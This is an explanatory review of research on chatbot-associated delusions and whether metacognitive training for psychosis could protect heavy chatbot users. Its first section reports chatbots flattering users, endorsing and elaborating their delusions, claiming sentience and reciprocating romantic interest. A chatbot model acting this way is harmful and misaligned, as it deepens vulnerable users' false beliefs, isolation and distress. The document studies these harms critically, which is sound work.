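# Can metacognitive training protect heavy chatbot users from reinforced false beliefs?

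## How chatbots can reinforce false beliefs, and how often it is reported

Metacognitive training is a short psychological programme, usually of eight to ten modules, designed to teach people with psychosis about thinking habits that contribute to delusions, such as drawing conclusions from very little evidence. In the past two years, psychiatrists and journalists have described a different kind of case, in which someone talks at great length with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, comes to believe something false (that the software is conscious, that strangers are watching, that he has overturned physics), and grows surer of it as the chatbot agrees. The press calls this "AI psychosis". No trial appears to have tested whether metacognitive training, or an adaptation of it, would protect such users. The answer depends first on how these conversations reinforce a belief and on who the users are.

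A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite clear contrary evidence, and that the person's community does not share. Conviction means how sure the person is, which clinicians usually ask them to rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Many people who are not ill have a few delusion-like ideas, and people who have more of them than most are called delusion-prone, with or without a diagnosis. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, follow earlier questionnaire research in distinguishing patients from other people by their preoccupation, conviction and distress, rather than by whether they have such ideas. If that is right, a chatbot could do harm just by making someone more convinced of, and more preoccupied with, an idea they already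 held loosely.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user regardless of the truth. In a delusional spiral, a chatbot's replies endorse a false belief and strengthen the user's commitment to it, which in turn leads the chatbot to endorse it more strongly as the conversation continues. An AI-associated delusion is one that began, grew or took its content during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

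### From a suspicion to a spiral

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a feedback loop. Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. For example, a man who suspects that his colleagues hold meetings behind his back might tell a chatbot. The chatbot replies that his instincts are sound and adds a new detail, perhaps that the manager's friendliness last week now looks like a cover. The next evening, he states the expanded suspicion as fact. The chatbot then generates its answer from a text that contains both his statement and its own earlier agreement, and the most likely continuation of such a text is more agreement.

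Dohnány and colleagues attribute a chatbot's tendency to agree, even in its first reply, to training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers tune it on human ratings of its answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. The ratings are a proxy for whether an answer did the person any good, which is much harder to judge. When someone wants to hear something untrue, an answer that agrees can be rated highly without helping them.

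To test whether the loop could occur, the same team had two copies of a small OpenAI model talk to each other for ten turns. One played a user with a higher or lower level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result is evidence only about the chatbot's half of the loop.

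Real conversations are harder to obtain. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a record of sycophancy. The researchers defined 28 codes for message content and had another language model apply them to every message. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

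Markers of sycophancy appear in more than 80 per cent of the chatbot messages in these logs according to the paper's introduction, and in more than 70 per cent according to its breakdown by category. Some of these markers are mild, such as summarising what the user has just said, but in 37.5 per cent of their messages the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion. Moore and colleagues noticed a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased a user's thought, extrapolated from it, and then told the user how unusual and far-reaching it was. This is the elaboration step, in which the chatbot adds to what the user said. The chatbots also presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and conversations lasted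 more than twice as long after such messages. This correlation doesn't show whether affection prolongs conversations or people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to express affection.

Logs also cannot show whether agreement changes what a user thinks, because they don't show how the same user would have reacted to disagreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports an experiment comparing people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic model. Sycophantic replies left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These people also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again, which would expose them to more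 agreement. An exploratory analysis found a possible reason for the effect: sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technologically naive users. However, the experiment involved ordinary conflicts, and it remains an inference that the overconfidence it found could develop into delusion.

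Chatbots can keep reinforcing a belief both within a conversation and across conversations. Within a conversation, each reply draws on the text so far, so an early agreement can still shape answers much later. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) also cite tests, including a benchmark called DelusionEval, that suggest safeguards weaken in long conversations. Across conversations, ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier chats in April 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the harms people reported to a support group began mostly in the second and third quarters of that year. They do not firmly attribute this to the memory feature, because OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and the number of users was already rising. Some users carried the belief over themselves. One of the 19 users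 in the chat logs asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

Mehta and colleagues tried to put numbers on the whole loop, using what is essentially the same set of logs. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and modelled how far earlier messages predict the next one. For a message from the user, the model has the form

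log-odds(user endorses a delusion) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each new delusional message adds to the corresponding z, which is multiplied by e^(−λ) every turn. β is the strength of a pathway's influence, and λ is the rate at which that influence fades, with a half-life of ln 2/λ turns. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages, making four pathways in all.

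| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the influenced speaker | Average push over the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but most of it is gone a turn later. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and fades more slowly. By far the largest average effect is that of the chatbot's earlier output on its later output, at 1.09 in log-odds, which about triples the odds that the next reply endorses a delusion. These estimates suggest that a good part of the problem is consistency, meaning that a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion once keeps endorsing it, whatever the user is doing at that moment. Public discussion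 has mostly blamed sycophancy.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user pathway, their model fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's past messages therefore help to predict the user's next one even after accounting for the user's own history. This is necessary to show that the chatbot influences the user rather than only echoing him, but it isn't sufficient, because something outside the log, such as a week without sleep, could both push a user towards delusion and change what he draws out of the chatbot. The labels are also noisy. In validation, about a third of the user messages that the software flagged as delusional were not judged delusional by most human raters. The model also covers only endorsements. Mehta and colleagues left refusals and corrections for later work, although the effect of those responses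 is what matters most for designing a remedy.

### How many people, and how badly

Hospital records give the smallest numbers. For a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' electronic notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They excluded anyone whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, and three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. The raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no chatbot use recorded in their notes.

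*JAMA Psychiatry* published the study on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The 28 cases are about one in 7,700 of these patients (0.013 per cent). Sixty-one per cent of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of the patients whose delusions only featured AI. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 64 per cent of the 28 cases, was the object of the delusion in 21 per cent, and rarely set off new symptoms.

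People with a first episode of psychosis can have had symptoms beforehand, because psychosis often builds up for some time before anyone diagnoses it. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". This is a bad time to have a chatbot that supplies agreeable answers at any hour.

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Of these, 95 were first-hand and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 reports (55.1 per cent). Among these, grandiose beliefs (58 reports) were more common than persecutory ones (35), and the most common theme was that the AI is conscious (47). Half of the 102 reports clearly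 described the chatbot validating the belief. The consequences described across all 185 reports included social isolation (56.8 per cent), the breakdown of a relationship (33.0 per cent), the loss of a job (16.8 per cent) and death by suicide (four reports).

Only 5.9 per cent of the reports mention a previous psychotic disorder, but the true share is likely to be higher, though nobody knows by how much. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains why 54.7 per cent of first-hand accounts mention some psychiatric diagnosis and only 8.9 per cent of second-hand ones do. The low figure therefore does not show that chatbots are driving healthy people into psychosis.

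The two samples also show nearly opposite patterns of new and existing illness. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot mostly made existing symptoms worse. Of the support group's reports, 44.9 per cent suggest a new mental illness and 11.4 per cent the worsening of an old one. Selection alone would produce such a gap. A hospital sees people already ill enough to need treatment, and its clinicians take a history that may reveal months of earlier symptoms. People who write to a group about chatbot harm already believe the chatbot caused the illness, and relatives may date its onset from when they could no longer overlook it. The raters also agreed poorly about which reports described a first illness (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

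Neither sample gives a rate for the population. The support group's reports have no denominator. The Vanderbilt sample has one, but it consists of mental health patients at a single centre, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot, and the search could find only cases in which a patient had mentioned AI and a clinician had written it down. Søren Østergaard, a co-author of a similar study of Danish records, says in PsyPost's *AI and mental health* that doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records hold "the tip of the iceberg". The records may undercount cases, but by an unknown amount. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected an influx of such patients after reading the news, but told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came.

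The only figure given as a share of chatbot users comes from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates that about 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, the number Morrin and colleagues cite for early 2026, that would be about 630,000 people a week. But the estimate covers people who show such signs for any reason, including those who were already ill and whom the chatbot did not affect. OpenAI also warns that detecting something so rare means accepting false positives, and that the numbers may change significantly as its methods change. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, addresses risk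 that builds up within and across conversations, but it deals with suicide, self-harm and violence and contains no new estimate for psychosis.

The evidence on mechanism also overlaps with the evidence on severity more than you would expect from the number of papers. Many of the 19 chat logs and all 185 reports came through the Human Line Project. Three of the papers therefore rest largely on people who came to one support group, most of whom used ChatGPT, where the model was recorded. These papers are good evidence that severe spirals happen and of what they look like, but they don't show what a typical heavy user experiences.

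### Is it psychosis, and what is heavy use?

Several researchers reject the term "AI psychosis", which the press uses for these cases. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that it groups together conditions that psychiatry has good reason to distinguish. One definition in the literature covers any adverse psychiatric symptom that starts or worsens after intense or prolonged chatbot use. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after chatting would have "AI psychosis" without having lost touch with reality. Grouping cases by what the delusion is about doesn't help either, because the same delusion can occur in conditions that may need different treatment. A conviction that the neighbours are spying, for example, occurs in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease. The Vanderbilt data support Nielsen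 and Osler on this point, since grouping by content would put the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use together with people whose psychosis was linked to a chatbot.

Others object to terms that imply AI causes psychosis. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, prefer "AI-associated psychosis", as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without specifying a diagnosis. Torous and his co-authors propose sorting cases by the chatbot's role, and the Vanderbilt raters used similar categories: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object.

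This dispute is partly about labels, but it also casts doubt on the counts. Nielsen and Osler point out that the standard marks of a delusion (certainty, resistance to argument, impossibility) do not separate it cleanly from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking. Raters had the same difficulty. Those who coded the 185 reports reached only moderate agreement on whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52), and those who judged users' messages for Mehta and colleagues reached a similar level (0.53). The most common theme in the reports is the belief that a chatbot is conscious, but a fair number of people who are not ill also entertain that idea. A stricter rule for counting it as a delusion would noticeably reduce the totals.

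"Heavy use" is defined even more vaguely. Morrin and colleagues coded "intensive use" when an account described it, which happened in 42 of 185 reports (22.7 per cent), but they give no threshold in hours or messages. The chat logs average 250 conversations and about 20,600 messages per person, counting both sides. The median conversation had 14 messages, so a small number of very long conversations must account for much of the volume. To be included, the Vanderbilt cases needed a documented link with chatbot use, but no minimum amount of use. The direction of influence is just as unclear, because somebody who is becoming psychotic may sleep little, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. Heavy use may contribute to the illness, be an early sign of it, or both. A study that compares heavy and light users at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

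The people in these studies fall into three groups, and a result about protection in one group cannot be assumed to apply to another. Patients, such as the Vanderbilt cases, have a psychotic illness, sometimes undiagnosed. Clinicians designed metacognitive training for people like them. Delusion-prone users have more odd ideas than most people but hold them loosely enough to get on with their lives. A chatbot could make them more convinced of these ideas and more preoccupied with them. No study has counted how many chatbot users are delusion-prone, though some of the support group's reports probably describe such people. Ordinary users who are misled, like the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, believe something false because a source they trusted told them so, and would normally drop the belief if they saw good evidence against it. People also move between groups, sometimes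 quickly. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were having their first episode, and many of those 17 might have passed for delusion-prone or ordinary users not long before it.

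## How metacognitive training works

Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward, who developed metacognitive training (MCT), met in 2001 as postdoctoral researchers at the University of British Columbia. Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, recall that both were dissatisfied with most laboratory research on psychosis, which measured things like memory and attention. They could not see how a poor memory would explain a specific symptom, such as a belief in a plot. A smaller line of research looked more promising. It studied cognitive biases, which are distortions in how people gather, weigh or remember information. Everyone has some, but patients with delusions seemed to show certain biases more strongly, even in tasks unrelated to their delusions. This suggested that the biases help produce delusions and are not just a by-product of them.

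In 2002 Dieter Naber, who directed the psychiatry department at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, urged Moritz to leave the "ivory tower of basic research" and run a group for patients. Moritz and his colleagues wrote eight modules within several weeks, sometimes only a week ahead of the group. They saved time by reusing pictures and stories from published experiments, many of which are still in the programme. Moritz and Woodward published the first account of the programme in 2007, and two optional modules, on self-esteem and stigma, came later.

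Metacognitive training works on patients' thinking habits before anyone discusses the delusion. Moritz, Andreou and colleagues (2014), in *Sowing the seeds of doubt*, call this a "back door approach". A trainer shows patients a blurred drawing or a beach scene and lets them discover that they can be sure of something and still be wrong. This is meant to help them start doubting the delusion too, without having to defend it against a therapist. Moritz and colleagues recommend the approach especially for patients who value their delusions or draw self-esteem from them. They also cite evidence that a more direct technique, using questions to uncover inconsistencies in the patient's conclusions, may damage the patient's relationship with the therapist. The same consideration probably applies to many people with AI-associated delusions, since grandiose beliefs were the most common kind in the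 support group's reports, and people do not readily give up a belief that makes them feel important.

The approach is indirect, but trainers are open about its purpose. At first they hid it because they feared that patients would feel insulted by a link between these biases and psychosis. Then a participant asked, "Why are we doing this?", and every module now includes an explanation.

### The thinking habits and their exercises

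The original eight modules cover five thinking habits and low mood. The exercises below come from the descriptions in *Sowing the seeds of doubt*.

| Habit | What it means | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided blame (module 1) | Tracing an event to a single cause, whether oneself, other people or circumstances | The group lists possible causes of all three kinds for an event such as failing an exam |
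| Jumping to conclusions (modules 2 and 7) | Deciding with high confidence on very little evidence | Fragments of a picture slowly add up to an object, or the group picks a painting's title from four options |
| Resistance to contrary evidence (module 3) | Keeping an interpretation as the evidence against it grows | A cartoon story appears in reverse order, and the group re-rates four interpretations after each picture |
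| Misreading others (modules 4 and 6) | Inferring too confidently what someone feels, thinks or knows | The group guesses feelings from faces, or works out what one character in a story can know |
| Overconfidence in errors (module 5) | Being too sure of wrong answers, especially false memories | People study a beach scene and often "remember" a ball that was not in it |

The man in the earlier example, who suspects that his colleagues meet behind his back, could show all five. He makes up his mind after seeing two closed doors. When a colleague shows him that the meeting was about the office lease, he remains just as certain. He remembers hearing his name through the door, although nobody said it. He blames everything on ill will, never on chance or his own actions. When the manager looks tired, he sees guilt.

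The evidence that these habits contribute to delusions is uneven. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded the results of 16 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies). They found moderate-quality evidence that people with psychosis jump to conclusions more than healthy people do. Inflexibility about beliefs had a medium-to-large association with delusional conviction. However, some of the studies measured inflexibility by asking patients whether they might be mistaken about the delusion, which is close to asking how convinced they are. The evidence was of lower quality for tasks that avoid this overlap, like the reversed cartoons.

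The results on blame depend on the measure. When researchers pool several measures, people with persecutory delusions tend to hold others responsible for bad events. But on one widely used questionnaire, which supplied most of the material in module 1, these patients differed little or not at all from healthy people in a related habit, taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. Moritz and his co-developers call the link between misreading others and delusions inconsistent. They kept the modules on misreading others because it causes trouble in social life anyway.

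### One session, from first guess to homework

A group has three to ten patients and needs little more than a quiet room and a projector. In *A practice-oriented review on effectiveness of metacognitive training (MCT) for psychosis*, Lemmers-Jansen and Moritz describe how a typical module runs. For example, in Module 3, on changing beliefs, patients have to revise an opinion several times.

The trainer first introduces the habit and explains that it is normal. Being stubborn, for example, is human and sometimes useful, since nobody could live while questioning everything. Other modules use everyday examples to make the same point. In Mad in America's *Metacognitive Training (MCT)*, Moritz mentions a study in which many Americans believed they had seen Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which is very unlikely because the character belongs to Warner Brothers. The trainer describes how the habit can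 feed a delusion when it becomes extreme only after giving such examples.

Patients spend most of the session on exercises. In an invented example that follows the module's plan, the first slide shows a man climbing through the window of a dark house and lists four interpretations: he is a burglar, he has locked himself out, he is playing hide-and-seek with his children, or he is training for the circus. Patients rate how plausible each one is, and most will favour the burglar. The next slide shows the man just before this, standing on the doorstep and patting his empty pockets, and the patients rate all four again. The last slide shows him leaving that morning, with his keys on the hall table behind him. The burglar now looks unlikely, and the patients can compare their final ratings with their first.

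The first picture was misleading, so the trainer can teach people to wait for enough evidence before making a strong judgement, without having to tell anyone that they were wrong. Researchers measure the habit with a similar task. *Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs based on aetiological models* describes a version in which people read three sentences about a scene and rate four interpretations after each one. Two of the interpretations are lures, which look plausible at first and less so later. The score is how far the ratings of the lures fall between the first sentence and the third, so a small fall indicates resistance to contrary evidence.

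Near the end, a slide headed "Transfer to psychosis" returns to the link with illness and describes someone whose delusion the habit helped to sustain. Patients may choose to talk about their own experiences, but the group does not examine anyone's delusion. *Metacognitive Training (MCT) for Psychosis*, a page on the programme from the Hamburg hospital UKE, recommends leaving such discussion to one-to-one sessions.

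Patients then take home a sheet with a summary and exercises that ask them to look for the habit in their own week. At their first session they also receive two cards to carry. The red card has space for the phone numbers of people to call in a crisis. According to Lemmers-Jansen and Moritz, the yellow card has three questions for moments when a situation feels threatening or insulting: what evidence the patient has, whether another explanation would fit, and whether the reaction is out of proportion even if the first interpretation is right.

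The sheet and the cards matter because the training has to work outside the sessions. Many patients don't do the homework because they forget, lack motivation or do not think they are ill, so Moritz and his colleagues added an app that sends short exercises every day. The yellow card would pose a further difficulty for heavy chatbot users, because they could easily type its first two questions into a chatbot, which would then select the evidence for them.

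The modules do not build on one another, so new patients can join at any time. Most language versions have two sets of exercises for each module, which lets patients repeat a lesson with new material. Sessions take place once or twice a week. In *Sex differences in neurocognitive response to metacognitive training in first-episode psychosis*, for instance, patients attended eight weekly sessions of an hour each, in groups of four to eight. The developers advise against group sessions for people who are hostile, whose thinking is very disordered, or whose delusions are so severe that they will not discuss them.

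### MCT+ and the other metacognitive therapies

MCT+, the individual version, is an option for some of those patients. It combines the group exercises with elements of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and the therapist and patient do discuss the delusion. The trial protocol *Investigating the efficacy of an individualized metacognitive therapy program (MCT+) for psychosis* sets out its 11 units. In the first, the therapist and patient write down the patient's current problems, including any delusion and how certain the patient is of it. Another unit explains the illness as a fire, with inherited vulnerability as the wood, stress as the spark and treatment as the extinguisher. A therapist can move this unit to the end for patients who do not yet accept that they are ill.

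The middle units start with a neutral exercise, followed by a personal question. To teach decision making, the therapist shows a line drawing that gains detail with each slide and asks the patient to say what it shows once they feel certain. Early answers are often wrong. The therapist then asks whether the patient has ever made a decision too hastily, and whether doing so started or strengthened the delusion. The unit on blame works the same way. If a patient takes a strange smell as proof of poisoning, the patient and therapist look for other causes, such as a chemical spill or being in an unfamiliar part of town. The therapist also performs a card trick to show that something that seems uncanny can have a simple explanation.

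The man with the suspicious colleagues, for example, would list every reason why a manager might be friendly one week, including the hidden plot. He could keep the plot on the list, but he would also assign some probability to the other explanations, and his conviction should fall as a result.

Two other treatments have confusingly similar names. Metacognitive therapy, developed by Adrian Wells, often goes by the same initials. It addresses people's beliefs about their own thinking, such as that worrying keeps them safe or that they cannot stop worrying, and tries to reduce worry and rumination whatever they are about. Moritz and Woodward did not know of it when they named metacognitive training, and *Sowing the seeds of doubt* calls it a "very different concept". Metacognitive reflection and insight therapy (MERIT), developed by Paul Lysaker and his colleagues, is a longer individual therapy.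 It helps people with psychosis form a fuller and more connected understanding of themselves and others, and so make sense of what has happened to them. Unlike metacognitive training, neither therapy uses puzzles to train people to spot particular reasoning errors, so results for one of the three treatments are not evidence about the others.

### What the beads task measures

Researchers usually measure jumping to conclusions with the beads task. In the version that *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* uses, participants see two jars, one with 60 red beads and 40 blue, the other with 40 red and 60 blue. The experimenter hides the jars, says that one has been chosen at random, and shows beads from it one at a time. Participants can see up to 20 beads and should name the jar only when they are sure. Anyone who decides after one or two beads counts as jumping to conclusions.

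Bayes' rule gives the probability that a choice is right at each point. Before the first bead the two jars are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A red bead is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the mainly red jar as from the other, so it multiplies the odds on that jar by 1.5. A blue bead divides them by 1.5. Only the lead of one colour over the other matters, and with a lead of d beads

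probability of the favoured jar = 1.5^d / (1 + 1.5^d)

An easier version has jars mixed 85:15, where each bead multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

| Lead, in beads | Odds, 60:40 jars | Probability, 60:40 jars | Probability, 85:15 jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 85% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 97% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | over 99.9% |

With 60:40 jars, someone who decides after one bead will be wrong four times in ten. Someone who decides after two beads of the same colour will be wrong about three times in ten, and after five of the same colour, about one time in eight.

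Experimenters normally fix the order of the beads in advance, and that order makes early decisions look even worse. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these studies, used a sequence that begins blue, red, red, blue, blue, red. After two beads the colours are level and the probability is back at 50 per cent, so a person who decided then had no more evidence than before the first bead. The probability first passes 80 per cent at the twelfth bead and peaks at 92 per cent at the fourteenth.

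In the 85:15 version, an early decision is much easier to defend. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* (Pytlik, Soll and colleagues, 2020) points out that two beads of the same colour already make one jar 97 per cent likely, yet healthy people usually ask for more. Patients who stop there are hasty compared with other people, but they are not reasoning badly. A person who cares only about being right, and loses nothing by drawing another bead, should keep drawing, but someone who is tired, anxious or bored has a reason to stop. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* reports that of 35 studies in one meta-analysis, only three clearly described the test conditions and two fully described how they paid people. Patients and healthy volunteers may therefore have had different reasons to hurry.

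More seriously, the task may largely measure general ability. Tripoli and colleagues tested 817 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population. Differences in IQ accounted statistically for 79 per cent of the gap between the groups in how many beads they asked for. That figure needs some caution, because the study measured everything at about the same time, and an episode of psychosis could lower someone's performance on both tests. An earlier study, *Data Gathering Bias*, found that patients with a first episode had 8.4 times the odds of deciding after a single bead, and still had 5.2 times the odds after the researchers adjusted for IQ, education, cannabis use, age and sex. But among Tripoli's patients, the number of beads had no relation to delusions, which is hard to reconcile with the theory in such a large group.

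Some people also misunderstand the beads task, for instance by forgetting that all the beads come from one jar. Pytlik and colleagues therefore gave 300 patients and 51 healthy people a clearer version, in which a fisherman catches fish from one of two ponds. Fifty-three per cent of the patients and 41 per cent of the healthy group decided after one or two fish. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few healthy participants the researchers could easily have missed a real one. How early patients decided was almost unrelated to how firmly they held their delusions (a correlation of about −0.1), and this result is more informative because the patient group was large.

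Moritz's own group found that patients waited longer than other people before deciding, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In *Prolonged rather than hasty decision-making in schizophrenia using the box task*, Moritz, Scheunemann and colleagues asked 101 patients and 101 matched people from an online panel which of two colours of ball would turn up more often as boxes opened. They warned everyone that the task might end early and that having no answer by then would count as an error. The patients waited for 5.8 balls on average and the comparison group for 2.9. Seventy per cent of the comparison group decided after one ball, against 26 per cent of the patients. Members of an online panel may hurry through such tasks. The colours also strictly alternated, so waiting gave nobody better evidence.

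One result did fit the researchers' expectations. Patients who reached a decision did so when they thought it 71 per cent likely to be right, while the comparison group decided at 81 per cent. Moritz and his colleagues call this liberal acceptance, a readiness to accept an idea on weak support, whether or not the decision is quick. Their study gives only tentative support for it. The patients were also less confident in their final answers than the comparison group, so the findings do not suggest general overconfidence.

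Findings conflict for delusion-prone people who are not patients. Tripoli and colleagues found that healthy people with more delusion-like experiences decided after seeing fewer beads, regardless of IQ. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, which used the same 60:40 sequence, found delusion-prone people no hastier than others. The beads task is therefore not a reliable way to identify chatbot users who need training, and a better score would not prove that training had protected them.

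### From less bias to less conviction

Metacognitive training is meant to work in a series of steps, described mostly by its developers and their collaborators. Patients learn about a bias and notice it in themselves. They become less sure of hasty judgements and look for more evidence, first in the exercises and later in daily life. When they apply this to their delusion, they become less convinced of it. This should make them less preoccupied and distressed, and reduce their symptoms overall.

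The developers have changed their minds about which part of the first step matters most. Early versions concentrated on jumping to conclusions and inflexible beliefs. After a large Dutch trial found no benefit, Moritz and his colleagues put more weight on reducing overconfidence and on using the lessons outside the group. In their 2022 retrospective, they suggest that lower confidence and more willingness to consider alternatives are the key to improvement, and that antipsychotic drugs may work partly in the same way. If they are right, the training acts on overconfidence, which sycophantic chatbots make worse, since agreement left ordinary users more certain that they were right.

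The least certain step is the transfer from the exercises to the delusion. A patient can learn that a man at a window need not be a burglar and still believe that the neighbours are spies. A delusion may rest on years of remembered "evidence", with no agreed answer to settle it, whereas the cartoon's answer is shown within minutes and doesn't affect the patient's pride or safety. MCT+ tries to make the transfer easier by having patient and therapist apply each lesson to the delusion together, so one would expect it to reduce conviction more than the group version does.

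A trial can test each link. If the links hold, bias should fall more in trained patients than in others. Conviction should fall only after bias does, and mostly in the patients whose bias fell. General symptoms and daily functioning should improve last. *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates outcomes that the training targets directly, including biases and delusions, from more distant ones such as self-esteem and functioning.

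Patients could also get better even if the chain is wrong, because weekly company, a trainer's attention or the modules on mood might reduce delusions without changing reasoning. To rule these out, a trial needs to include a comparison group that gets as much time and attention, and to measure bias and conviction several times during treatment. If conviction fell while bias stayed the same, either the training works in another way or the bias test is a poor one. The problems with the beads task make the second explanation a real possibility.

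## What trials of metacognitive training found

A recent review, *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia*, counts more than 40 clinical trials of metacognitive training and at least ten meta-analyses of the results. Most of the meta-analyses conclude that the training reduces delusions, but estimates of the effect range from close to zero to fairly large, even though the meta-analyses draw on many of the same trials.

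Results are given as an effect size, Hedges' g, which is the difference between trained patients and a comparison group in standard deviations. About 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.4, the average trained patient does better than about two-thirds of the comparison group. Some trials score delusions separately, and others give only a total for "positive symptoms", which include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

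### The pooled results

*Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT): a systematic meta-review of its effectiveness* (Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues, 2025) gathered the meta-analyses available by September 2023 and recalculated their effects with a single method. Seven of the eight meta-analyses it could analyse favoured the training on at least one outcome. The meta-analyses overlapped very heavily in the trials they included, so their agreement is weaker support than seven independent results would be.

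Five of the meta-analyses show how results and inclusion rules varied. Van Oosterhout, Smit and colleagues (2015), in *Metacognitive training for schizophrenia spectrum patients*, included only studies with a comparison group and found no significant effect on any outcome. Eichner and Berna (2016) pooled slightly more studies and did find effects. Liu and colleagues (2018) included only randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the training. Burlingame and colleagues re-analysed an earlier paper that Moritz and others had criticised for misclassifying studies, and they also ended up with only randomised trials. Penney and colleagues included studies of any design, even those without a comparison group, and added unpublished data that investigators sent them.

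| Meta-analysis | Positive symptoms: studies (randomised + other) | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Delusions: studies (randomised + other) | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Oosterhout and colleagues | 6 + 3 | 0.26 (−0.003 to 0.52) | 7 + 0 | 0.23 (−0.04 to 0.50) |
| Eichner and Berna | 9 + 2 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.57) | 9 + 2 | 0.41 (0.07 to 0.75) |
| Liu and colleagues | not pooled | | 11 + 0 | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.64) |
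| Burlingame and colleagues | 8 + 0 | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.37) | not pooled | |
| Penney and colleagues | 23 + 13 | 0.47 (0.30 to 0.65) | 13 + 9 | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.89) |

The table gives the recalculated effects, which differ a little from those Penney and colleagues published. They reported effects of 0.69 for delusions, 0.50 for positive symptoms, 0.26 for hallucinations and 0.16 for cognitive biases, based on 40 reports covering 1,816 people.

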